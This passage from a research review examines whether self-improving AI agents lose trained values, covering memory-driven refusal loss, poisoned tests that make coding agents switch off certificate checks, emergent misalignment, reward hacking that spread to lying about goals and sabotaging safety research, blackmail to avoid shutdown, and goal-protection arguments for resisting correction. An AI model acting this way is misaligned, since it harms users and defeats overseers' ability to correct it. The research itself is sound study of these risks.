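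The largest drop in refusals came from memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds working through SWE-bench and condensing its experience into strategies. It refused 99.4 percent of a set of requests for harmful programs before this, but only 54.4 percent when given the strategies. The share of requests that led to successful harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining cases, about a quarter of the total, the agent did not refuse but also did not produce successful harmful code.

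The model's weights did not change, so its trained disposition to refuse was still there, but the notes overrode it. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9 percent. Removing the notes should fully restore the original behavior. If the notes are part of the agent, this counts as a change in its values, but one that is much easier to undo than a change in the weights.

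The workflow experiment came closest to accepting changes based only on capability. A program called AFlow started with a single step that writes an answer, spent 20 rounds searching for better arrangements, and kept the one that did best on ordinary programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The winning arrangement looked harmless. It wrote three answers independently and selected one. Shao and colleagues found that it tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could mean working attack code rather than a mock-up.

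A rough calculation suggests that choosing among three answers could account for most of the drop. It assumes that each answer has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and that the selecting step always picks a non-refusal when there is one. The agent then refuses only when all three answers are refusals, which happens about 4.8 percent of the time (0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363). In reality, three answers to the same request probably tend to agree, so something else may have contributed. Either way, an edit can weaken a constraint without removing it or changing the model's own readiness to refuse.

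The results for tools are harder to interpret as drift. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a riskier one behaved unsafely in about 65 percent of cases, but the test involved a single reuse, not a long chain. In a related test, agents had to decide whether to adopt outside software that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7 percent of the time, but 69 percent when the researchers told it to assess safety first. It could evidently detect many of the dangers but did not check for them unprompted.

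### Does harmless experience make agents less safe?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of memory more systematically in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026). Seven language models collected experience from harmless tasks only, either on websites or in a simulated household, and were then given harmful ones. All seven became less safe on all three safety tests. On a web browsing test, for instance, the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed rose from 37 to 50 percent.

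Longer inputs can make language models behave worse, whatever the inputs contain. To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browsing tasks that five of the models completed, this time with memories that grew as the agents worked.

| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
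|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the experience was responsible, even though it all came from harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where experience had turned a safe response unsafe. Many involved general routines, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Others involved steps that are fine in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. An agent learns how to proceed from finished tasks, but it learns little from them about when to stop.

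Some of the failures had another cause. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously got stuck on. These agents became more capable but showed no sign of being less willing to refuse. Counting completed harmful tasks doesn't separate these two changes, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in ability.

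The researchers also tried to remedy this by mixing in experience from 50 harmful tasks. In one version, the agent had refused all of them. This largely prevented the rise in harmful behavior, but the agents also did worse on harmless tasks because they refused too much. If they had learned what was wrong with the harmful tasks, they would have had no reason to refuse the harmless ones. Experience seems mostly to have raised or lowered their general readiness to act.

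That makes these results limited evidence about Soares's claim, which concerns the aims that drive a system. HarmBench and similar tests measure whether a model refuses requests that its developers consider unacceptable. A model can start refusing fewer of these requests and still be honest, careful with other people's data and willing to be shut down. It can also keep refusing for reasons that have little to do with caring about the harm.

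The before-and-after comparisons narrow down the explanation. When an agent at first refused a request and later carried it out, something it acquired in between displaced the constraint. But these studies cannot show how much of the change occurred because refusing was never rewarded. The closest they come to testing this is adding refusals to the memory, which changed what the agents saw as well as what they kept.

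### Does the damage build up?

Training on self-written problems eroded safety gradually, as the selection model would predict if ability and alignment were negatively correlated. With memory, the decline was sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tried ten test queries on it every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

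The feedback in this case was complete, but the rating rewarded the refund, and a customer's pleasure is a poor measure of what the business wants. The agent turned a single misleading success into a general policy. Checks based on the average change per step would have given little warning.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmful behavior increased mostly at the beginning and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level. The increase may have slowed because the agents retrieved only three pieces of experience at a time, which limited how much a growing memory could influence any one decision. This explanation is simpler than supposing that something was pulling the agents back toward their original values. Agents behaved less safely when the researchers let them retrieve more pieces at once. Safety also declined further in runs of more than 800 steps, so the apparent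 plateau may not last.

### Errors in ordinary work

Refusal tests leave out most of what people want from an assistant, such as discretion, honesty about missing information and respect for other people's decisions. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested these qualities in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first worked through five tasks and could update its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further updates and gave it five more tasks, each of which it could complete safely.

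In 720 tests across three language models, agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for unchanged agents. The self-updated agents also had safety failures in 43.9 percent of the tests, while the unchanged agents had none.

The unchanged agent had zero failures because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started each sequence with 12 candidate tests and kept five that the unchanged agent completed safely. A program then revised each test up to five times to find a version that only the updated agent failed. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures exist and what they look like, but it cannot show how often they occur. Das and colleagues caution that the cases they found may not be representative.

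A fairer comparison counts every version of every test that the search produced. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32 percent) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24 percent). Both agents failed on 591 attempts, only the updated agent failed on 514, and only the unchanged agent failed on 242. Some of those 242 are probably due to chance, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, but in others an update may have made the agent safer.

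Even this comparison is biased toward finding harm, because the program was revising the tests to make the updated agent fail. Many of the tests are also rewordings of one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The same model, Kimi K2.5, judged all the results, including its own. With those reservations, updating made failures about a third more common, a much smaller effect than in the headline figures.

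The failures bear more directly on the dispute than refusals do. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the caller asked it to, though it should have hidden them by default. Others treated pressure to be complete or quick as permission to skip a confirmation. Rules containing phrases such as "always" or "all future" often overrode the safety instructions at the top of the agent's own files. Updates to tools led to failures in 56 percent of the tests, compared with 39 percent for updates to instructions and 37 percent for updates to memory.

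For one model, the researchers also had another AI system label the agents' written reasoning without telling it how each case had ended. By its labels, updated agents overrode a safety boundary in 39 percent of these records, compared with 21 percent for unchanged agents. This suggests that updated agents weigh their aims differently, as well as being less inclined to refuse.

In most of these cases, the agent applied a new lesson too broadly. Combining a user's insurance records with their calendar helps prepare for a doctor's appointment, but it breaches the user's privacy when the agent does it for an employer. As Soares would expect, the agent's new method carried over, but it also overrode a limit that the unchanged agent had respected in the same situation. The updating agents received feedback on whether they completed a task but never on safety, so nothing discouraged them from applying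 lessons too broadly. The study compares agents only before and after their five tasks, so it does not show whether longer chains of tasks would do more damage.

### A bad instruction that nothing removes

Roesner and Kohno come closest to isolating the role of selection. They studied sabotage in which an attacker supplies the tests that a coding agent uses to improve itself. An agent could pass these tests only by no longer verifying websites' identities. That was acceptable on the test servers, but on the open internet it would let an attacker intercept the connection.

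The researchers tried this on SICA, on Hyperagents and on a modified Darwin Gödel Machine. In seven of 11 runs, the agent wrote itself a tool or an instruction that switched the check off, and then switched it off in every attempt at ordinary programming tasks. It usually did this even in programs where the web connection was incidental, such as one that looks up a city's location.

After removing the sabotage, they let one contaminated agent from each system keep improving itself for several generations under different tests. The table gives the number of insecure programs in 30 attempts after the last generation.

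| Continued on | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalize the fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

On the clean tasks, an agent scored equally well with or without the insecure habit, and every successor inherited it. When the tests penalized the habit, it became rarer or disappeared. Only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA rewrote it to apply in fewer cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes still used it. Since only the tests differed, the contrast is due to selection, not poor generalization.

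The general security tasks failed even though Roesner and Kohno had added a task that covered this fault. Nothing in the task's wording suggested a secure web address, so it triggered the bad instruction only about half the time. An agent could pass by luck, so there was little pressure to fix the fault.

The experiment concerns a bad habit that persisted, whereas the original dispute is about good values that disappear. An instruction, good or bad, stays in place if the selection rule neither favors nor penalizes it and no edit happens to change it. Random edits did not remove the insecure instruction over these few generations, so they might not remove a harmless safeguard either. Written instructions may be more durable than the model of random drift assumes. The experiment does count against the hope that agents will correct such faults without being rewarded for it. None of the three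 did so on the clean tasks, although the models behind them wrote secure code by default.

### Agents that kept their constraints

Some agents in the same experiments did not drift. In eight runs, the three systems improved themselves on clean tasks from the start, and the evolved agents wrote no insecure programs in 240 attempts. One agent built a tool that could switch the check off on request, but never used it that way. These runs lasted four to 12 generations and tested a single safeguard that did not lower the agents' performance. Under the selection model, this kind of constraint should last longest.

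Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, and most of the changes were ordinary improvements to coding tools. They monitored the agents and their code but did not test the agents' values before and after the changes, so they could have missed a small decline. Roesner and Kohno also cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated humans greatly reduced the loss of safety.

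The instructions that guide self-improvement can accidentally prevent harmful changes. The original Darwin Gödel Machine instructs its agents to propose general improvements rather than changes suited to particular tasks. Its designers wrote this instruction to discourage overfitting, not for security, but it kept the harmful tools in Roesner and Kohno's attack from appearing in preliminary trials. They had to rewrite it before the attack worked.

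Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided unsafe changes in one system but not in another. In the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, it faced the sabotaged tests in two runs and never made the insecure option its default. It looked for a safe way to handle the errors, or built a tool that switched the check off only on request. Keeping the safeguard lowered its scores considerably, and the agents it produced passed only 20 and 40 percent of the sabotaged tests. Critics who expect a model's trained values to shape the changes it proposes can cite this case.

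In SICA, the same model wrote the insecure instruction and followed it on every ordinary task. During that run, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed applying it only where necessary. The review committee asked for simpler wording. The instruction reached the final version unchanged because it was what passed the tests.

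## How far do trained values reach, and do they survive further training?

In most of the self-modifying agents described so far, the language model stayed fixed and only its harness changed. Abilities and values can be compared more closely in experiments where people train the model itself, because the experimenters know what the training rewarded and can repeat it with one thing changed. In these experiments, a value can fail either because it never extended beyond the situations in which the model learned it or because later training on something else eroded it.

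### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known illustration of Soares's claim is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

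It happened in other games too. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing.

These agents kept their skills and missed the intended goal, as Soares would predict, but their training had treated the two differently. The obstacles changed from level to level, so the agents had to learn a general way of getting past them. The coin never moved, so they earned the same reward whether they pursued the coin or just headed for the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably.

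Soares's defenders can reply that these researchers knew which feature to vary, while the developers of a general agent usually won't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a partial answer. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, which a rare level with the coin in an odd place hardly affects. The paper studies training that instead minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, so the rare level matters a great deal. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization. In experiments, existing methods based on the idea resisted it better than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal solution. The approach also requires that the training be able to produce the odd level.

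Language models also generalize from the wrong feature when the evidence is ambiguous. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed nine models a series of choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user always preferred an option that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked which option the user would pick. The models picked the option with the user's preferred value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. But they were predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, so the result shows how models interpret evidence about values and provides little evidence about the models' own values.

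Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to seek an object of one shape and color in a maze, then retrained most of them to seek a different object. The retrained agents still favored features of the old goal, even features that the new one lacked. Old values also hindered new ones. If both goals were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about the new shape.

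This gives some support to critics who expect values to last, since nothing in the later training rewarded the old preference. But an agent that acquired a bad preference early would tend to keep it too, and might learn a better one less well as a result. The agents were also simple image-based networks that went through only two stages of training.

### Harmless training and weaker refusals

In language models, early evidence suggested that further training could weaken trained values. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that it could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the new examples were harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among several studies in which a small amount of data was enough to have this kind of effect.

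*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares the abilities and safety of models after further training on different records of agents at work, only some of which contained harmful actions. All of the models did worse on tests of truthfulness, toxicity, gender bias and dangerous knowledge, and by similar amounts. None did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. But how badly the models behaved as agents depended heavily on which records they were trained on. A general drop in safety scores therefore seems to be a different effect from a change in what a model will do as an agent.

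The same training left knowledge intact and damaged safety, which looks like the asymmetry Soares describes, but the reason may simply be that the model had received much more training in knowledge. A model learns academic knowledge from an enormous amount of text, while it learns to refuse requests in a much shorter stage near the end. A fair comparison would teach a model a new ability and a new value with the same amount of training and see which faded first.

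Safety training can also survive further training. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut found that it persisted in language-model agents when later training made them more helpful.

### Reading about good behavior and being rewarded for it

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether good values spread. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its initial training on general text. They trained one copy on about 230,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI has a chance to misbehave and chooses not to. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI does misbehave, while a control copy skipped this stage. All three copies then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety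 training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small, and they were smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook. In tests based on ordinary conversations, documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs mostly led to similar scores, and both copies did at least as well as the control. The copy trained on stories of bad AIs did best on one test, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being. On agentic tests, such as programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

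One side result supports the critics. The final stage of training rewarded only mathematics, coding and reasoning, yet scores on every conversation test except one about blackmail rose during that stage. In the model of repeated change, this would be a positive correlation between ability and tested alignment. But some of those tests require careful reasoning, so part of the improvement may be a gain in ability.

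In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good conduct directly. They wrote realistic conversations that called for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95 percent was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

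The model with the extra 5 percent did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 outside tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. It also matched or exceeded the baseline on every test of ability the researchers ran. For example, it solved 30.5 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, compared with 23.4 percent for the baseline.

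A stricter experiment tested how far these values reach. The researchers limited the extra data to conversations about health, then tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Some of the gain across the main tests came from greater caution. The model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But in cases where neither model refused, it still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests.

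A difference in training helps reconcile the two studies. One model read about what other AIs did, while the other earned rewards for what it did itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether this mattered by keeping the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. Exposure to the right situations was not enough, since the improvement largely disappeared and none of the remaining differences from the baseline was significant.

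The timing also differed. OpenAI's invented documents came before the reinforcement learning, which then did nothing to support what they taught, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits until training ended. This made values part of the acceptance rule, with a weight of 5 percent of the data. Their result shows that such a small share can have a large effect, but not whether the traits would last through a long run of training that rewarded ability alone.

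They did test persistence in two other ways. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged good advice, so the training had not simply made the beneficial model harder to steer.

The other test was further training on bad medical advice. The beneficial model then lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. This comparison is weaker because the control was not the baseline from the main experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

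### One narrow fault, many others

Bad behavior can spread at least as far. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended violence, and others said AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

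This result is hard to reconcile with the simple form of Soares's claim, that values stay close to the situations in which a model learned them. Nobody had trained the model to give violent advice or to have views on the future of humanity, but changing one skill had led to something like a change of character.

Owain Evans, who leads the group behind the finding, explained it in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A language model has learned from its training text what many kinds of people are like. A character who is malicious about code but kind about everything else is rare in that text. A generally malicious character is more familiar, so the model fits the new examples by adopting that character. In a related experiment, the group trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, which together matched only Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and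 express his political views, although none of the facts were about politics.

Researchers still dispute the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe two rival accounts, one based on the intentions that the training data imply and another on features of the training process. They also warn that common measurements depend heavily on the questions and on the AI model that grades the answers, and may confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They trained eight models on 13 datasets, and comparison models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports a broad but uneven change, and found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would later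 answer badly.

Good values spread unevenly too. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, taken from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They then measured how each model treated 66 values when they conflicted. Training on one value changed how the models treated many others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). A comparison based on the models' internal activity predicted this better (0.45), but still left much unexplained.

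A developer can't assume that changing one value will leave the others unchanged, or that the side effects will be intuitive. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In a self-improving system, an edit might therefore disturb values with no obvious connection to the task.

Evans expects that training a model on one narrow virtue can improve it broadly, just as training on one narrow fault can corrupt it broadly. The health experiment at OpenAI is an example of such improvement. But he sees a practical difference, because developers want a very particular set of values and very high reliability, and almost any other set of values counts as misaligned. With a billion users, a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehavior would affect a million people. Training on one virtue can therefore improve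 a model without making it as well aligned or as reliable as developers need.

Mixing good examples into harmful training data can also leave faults that are hard to find. Evans's group mixed ordinary recipes with seafood recipes that secretly contained something poisonous. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The good examples had confined the misalignment to topics connected with the sea, so a test that didn't include those topics would have missed it.

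### When the score rewards the fault

Betley and colleagues chose bad training data on purpose, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a similar change can follow when a model learns to score well. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary of the study, the researchers first taught a model facts about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways.

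Evans described some of this behavior to Qureshi. When a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then replied that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

The experiment rewarded cheating, but it never rewarded lying about goals or sabotage. The model generalized from cheating to those behaviors on its own. The two explanations of value drift are usually rivals, but both applied here. Selection introduced the fault, and it did so much damage because value-like traits carry over so well. The same could happen to a self-improving agent whose benchmark can be cheated. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that disabled its own detector had learned this kind of trick, although nobody tested whether that affected its behavior elsewhere.

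How the model interprets the cheating seems to affect how far it spreads. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model to do the undesirable thing. A model that cheats because it was asked to has less reason to become a cheat in general. This fits Evans's account, in which training changes the character the model thinks it is playing.

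Training a model to maximize a score can weaken its adherence to constraints, even if the score measures useful work accurately. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but could score higher on by breaking them. In one, the agent processed jobs by calling outside services, and its instructions limited the number of calls. It could exceed the limit, and the extra calls produced real extra output. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to maximize the output. The model did more genuine work but also broke the limit far more often. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the rules, the model broke them in 97.9 percent of its attempts at such tasks after 128 updates.

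On a software task scored from test reports, training raised the reported score while the model did less actual repair. The trained model also broke rules on some tasks where the original model had never done so in the recorded attempts. The rules were visible to the model throughout, so it did not lack information about what its operators wanted.

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the record showed a violation. If *V*(break) is the highest reward available by breaking a rule and *V*(keep) the highest available without doing so, a penalty *λ* makes compliance the best strategy when

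*λ* > *V*(break) − *V*(keep).

Suppose breaking the limit earns 0.9 and the best permitted plan earns 0.6. Any penalty above 0.3 then removes the incentive. In practice, the model trained with the penalty improved at both its work and following the rules, and the penalty partly reversed violations that a model had already learned. The model also adjusted when the instructions allowed more, so it had not just become more cautious across the board.

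### Do reasons travel further than examples?

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, leading AI models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures of Anthropic's Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. This training was good enough for chat but did not carry over to situations where the model acted by itself.

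The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but misbehavior in three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then trained it on new examples in which the AI still declined but also discussed its values and why they mattered, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. The AI behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have made the difference.

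An even less similar set of examples worked at least as well. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and the model only gives advice. Training on them brought the rate to about 1 percent with a small fraction of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

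By contrast, training on near-copies of the test could produce a low rate of misbehavior on the test that hid a failure to generalize. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents, as OpenAI had, and got a much better result. Material about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of it dealt specifically with blackmail. The result may have been better than OpenAI's because the documents discussed the model's own intended character at length, because the stories described the thinking behind good decisions, or because the training that followed was different. Anthropic and OpenAI also used different models and tests, so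 the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment kept rising. But that training rewarded harmlessness, so we learn that good values and rewards for good behavior reinforce each other, but very little about what happens when the rewards stop. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, on a project in which AI agents devised alignment training, acknowledges that the team had not tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

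The model also seemed not to have fully taken on the values it learned. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name.

### Abilities and safety under the same change

A direct test of Soares's claim has to put abilities and values through the same change of situation. Several well-known comparisons don't do this, though they seem to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out once they have tools. But developers have trained models extensively to be capable agents, and Anthropic's experience suggests that safety training has not always kept pace. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safe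 behavior learned in widely used languages often weakens in languages with little training text, but models are generally less able in those languages too.

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison. They trained some agents to imitate a teacher that performed tasks safely and others to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. They did this for a simple mathematical control problem, a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a given place, and a language model that handled customer records. On tasks from the training set, the agents copied both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, they copied the safe teacher considerably less well than the one that ignored safety.

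Slutzky and colleagues offer an explanation from control theory. Suppose *K*(*Q*) is the best way of acting when the task is *Q*. The Lipschitz constant of *K* is the largest value of

(change in *K*) / (change in *Q*)

over all pairs of tasks, so it measures how sharply the right behavior can change when the task changes a little. They prove for their control problem that, under certain conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the agent has to guard against disturbances. A function that changes sharply is harder to learn from examples. A quadcopter shows why. If its destination moves slightly, the direct route moves slightly as well, but the safe route may suddenly have to go around the other side of a forbidden area.

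No score rewarded either group of agents for cutting corners, so selection can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that safe behavior generalizes less well than ability. But its explanation differs from Soares's, because the agents had trouble working out what safe behavior required in a new case, which is largely a matter of skill. A quadcopter that strays into a forbidden area may simply have planned badly. If that is the main problem, more capable systems could become safer as they got better at planning, provided they still aimed to be safe.

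Shen's experiment helps estimate how much depends on what training rewards. After training on tasks about resource limits, two versions of the model faced 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence changed during the work. Both versions completed all of the work, so their abilities carried over. The version trained for output alone finished without breaking a rule 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the version also trained with the penalty. Poor generalization and incomplete learning during training could together explain roughly the 10.9 percent of cases in which the second version still broke a rule. In this one small model, changing what training rewarded closed about three quarters of the gap between finishing the work and finishing it within the rules.

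## Can an improving system keep its values on course?

When trained values have lasted through further training, developers were usually still rewarding them. A loop that accepts changes only for raising ability doesn't reward those values, so something else would have to keep the system close to them. The system might do this itself, if it protects its goals or wants people to correct it. People might do it by taking part in every step, or they might delegate the work to AI systems that study how to align their successors.

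### A system that protects its own goals

An agent that has a goal also has a reason to keep it, because its future versions will work toward whatever goals they have then. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Such an agent also has reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps it from then on. But a change that subtly altered its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. He therefore expects capable systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions serve the same ones.

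Omohundro allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to itself, as when an agent wants its own stored goal to have the value zero. A goal might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. And an agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, to deter them from attacking.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their agent chooses an action and, at the same time, the goal or the way of acting that its next version will have. It values each choice as

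E[*u*(what happens next) + *γ* × (value of what the next version goes on to do)],

where E is the average over what the agent expects, *u* measures how well events serve a goal, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant future. The result depends on which goal *u* stands for and on whether the agent predicts its next version correctly.

Suppose an AI plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that rates every situation as perfect. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call "hedonistic" judges the future by the goal it will have then, so it uses the bug. Their "ignorant" agent judges by its present goal but assumes that it will go on acting as before, whatever it changes. It therefore can't tell harmless modifications from ruinous ones and may make either. The "realistic" agent also judges by its present goal, but it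 foresees that with the new goal it would play chess badly, so it leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original goal.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and chooses perfectly. It also assumes that neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. The proof covers only the agent's changes to itself, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

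Present agents are far from meeting these conditions. An agent that foresaw most effects of its edits but missed a few would pass small errors to its successor, which would protect the altered goals as firmly as the first agent protected the original ones. Imperfect goal protection therefore slows drift but does not restore the original values.

Goal protection also preserves mistakes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist developers' later attempts to change that goal. If developers meant the agent's goal to develop as it learned what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Developers who rely on goal protection therefore have to get the values right at the start.

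When the acceptance rule is based only on ability, an agent can protect its goals only by not proposing edits that would change them. But the rule will favor a less careful agent whose edits score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a safeguard in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and lost considerable performance as a result. In SICA, it criticized an insecure instruction but still passed it on.

Models sometimes protect themselves from people. Carlsmith notes that in tests, models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown, mostly in pursuit of recognizable goals such as being helpful or finishing a task. So far, they seem to protect themselves less well from their own edits. The coding agent that wrote itself strategies from harmless work began to accept harmful requests and did nothing to restore its earlier refusals.

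### Would a system refuse to build its successor?

An AI that wants its goals to last faces much the same problem as its developers. If it cannot tell whether a more capable successor would share its goals, building that successor might defeat those goals.

A simple calculation shows when it would hold back. Suppose the present system can achieve one unit of what it wants, a successor with the same goals could achieve *G* units, and a successor with different goals would achieve none. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building it pays when

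*p* × *G* > 1.

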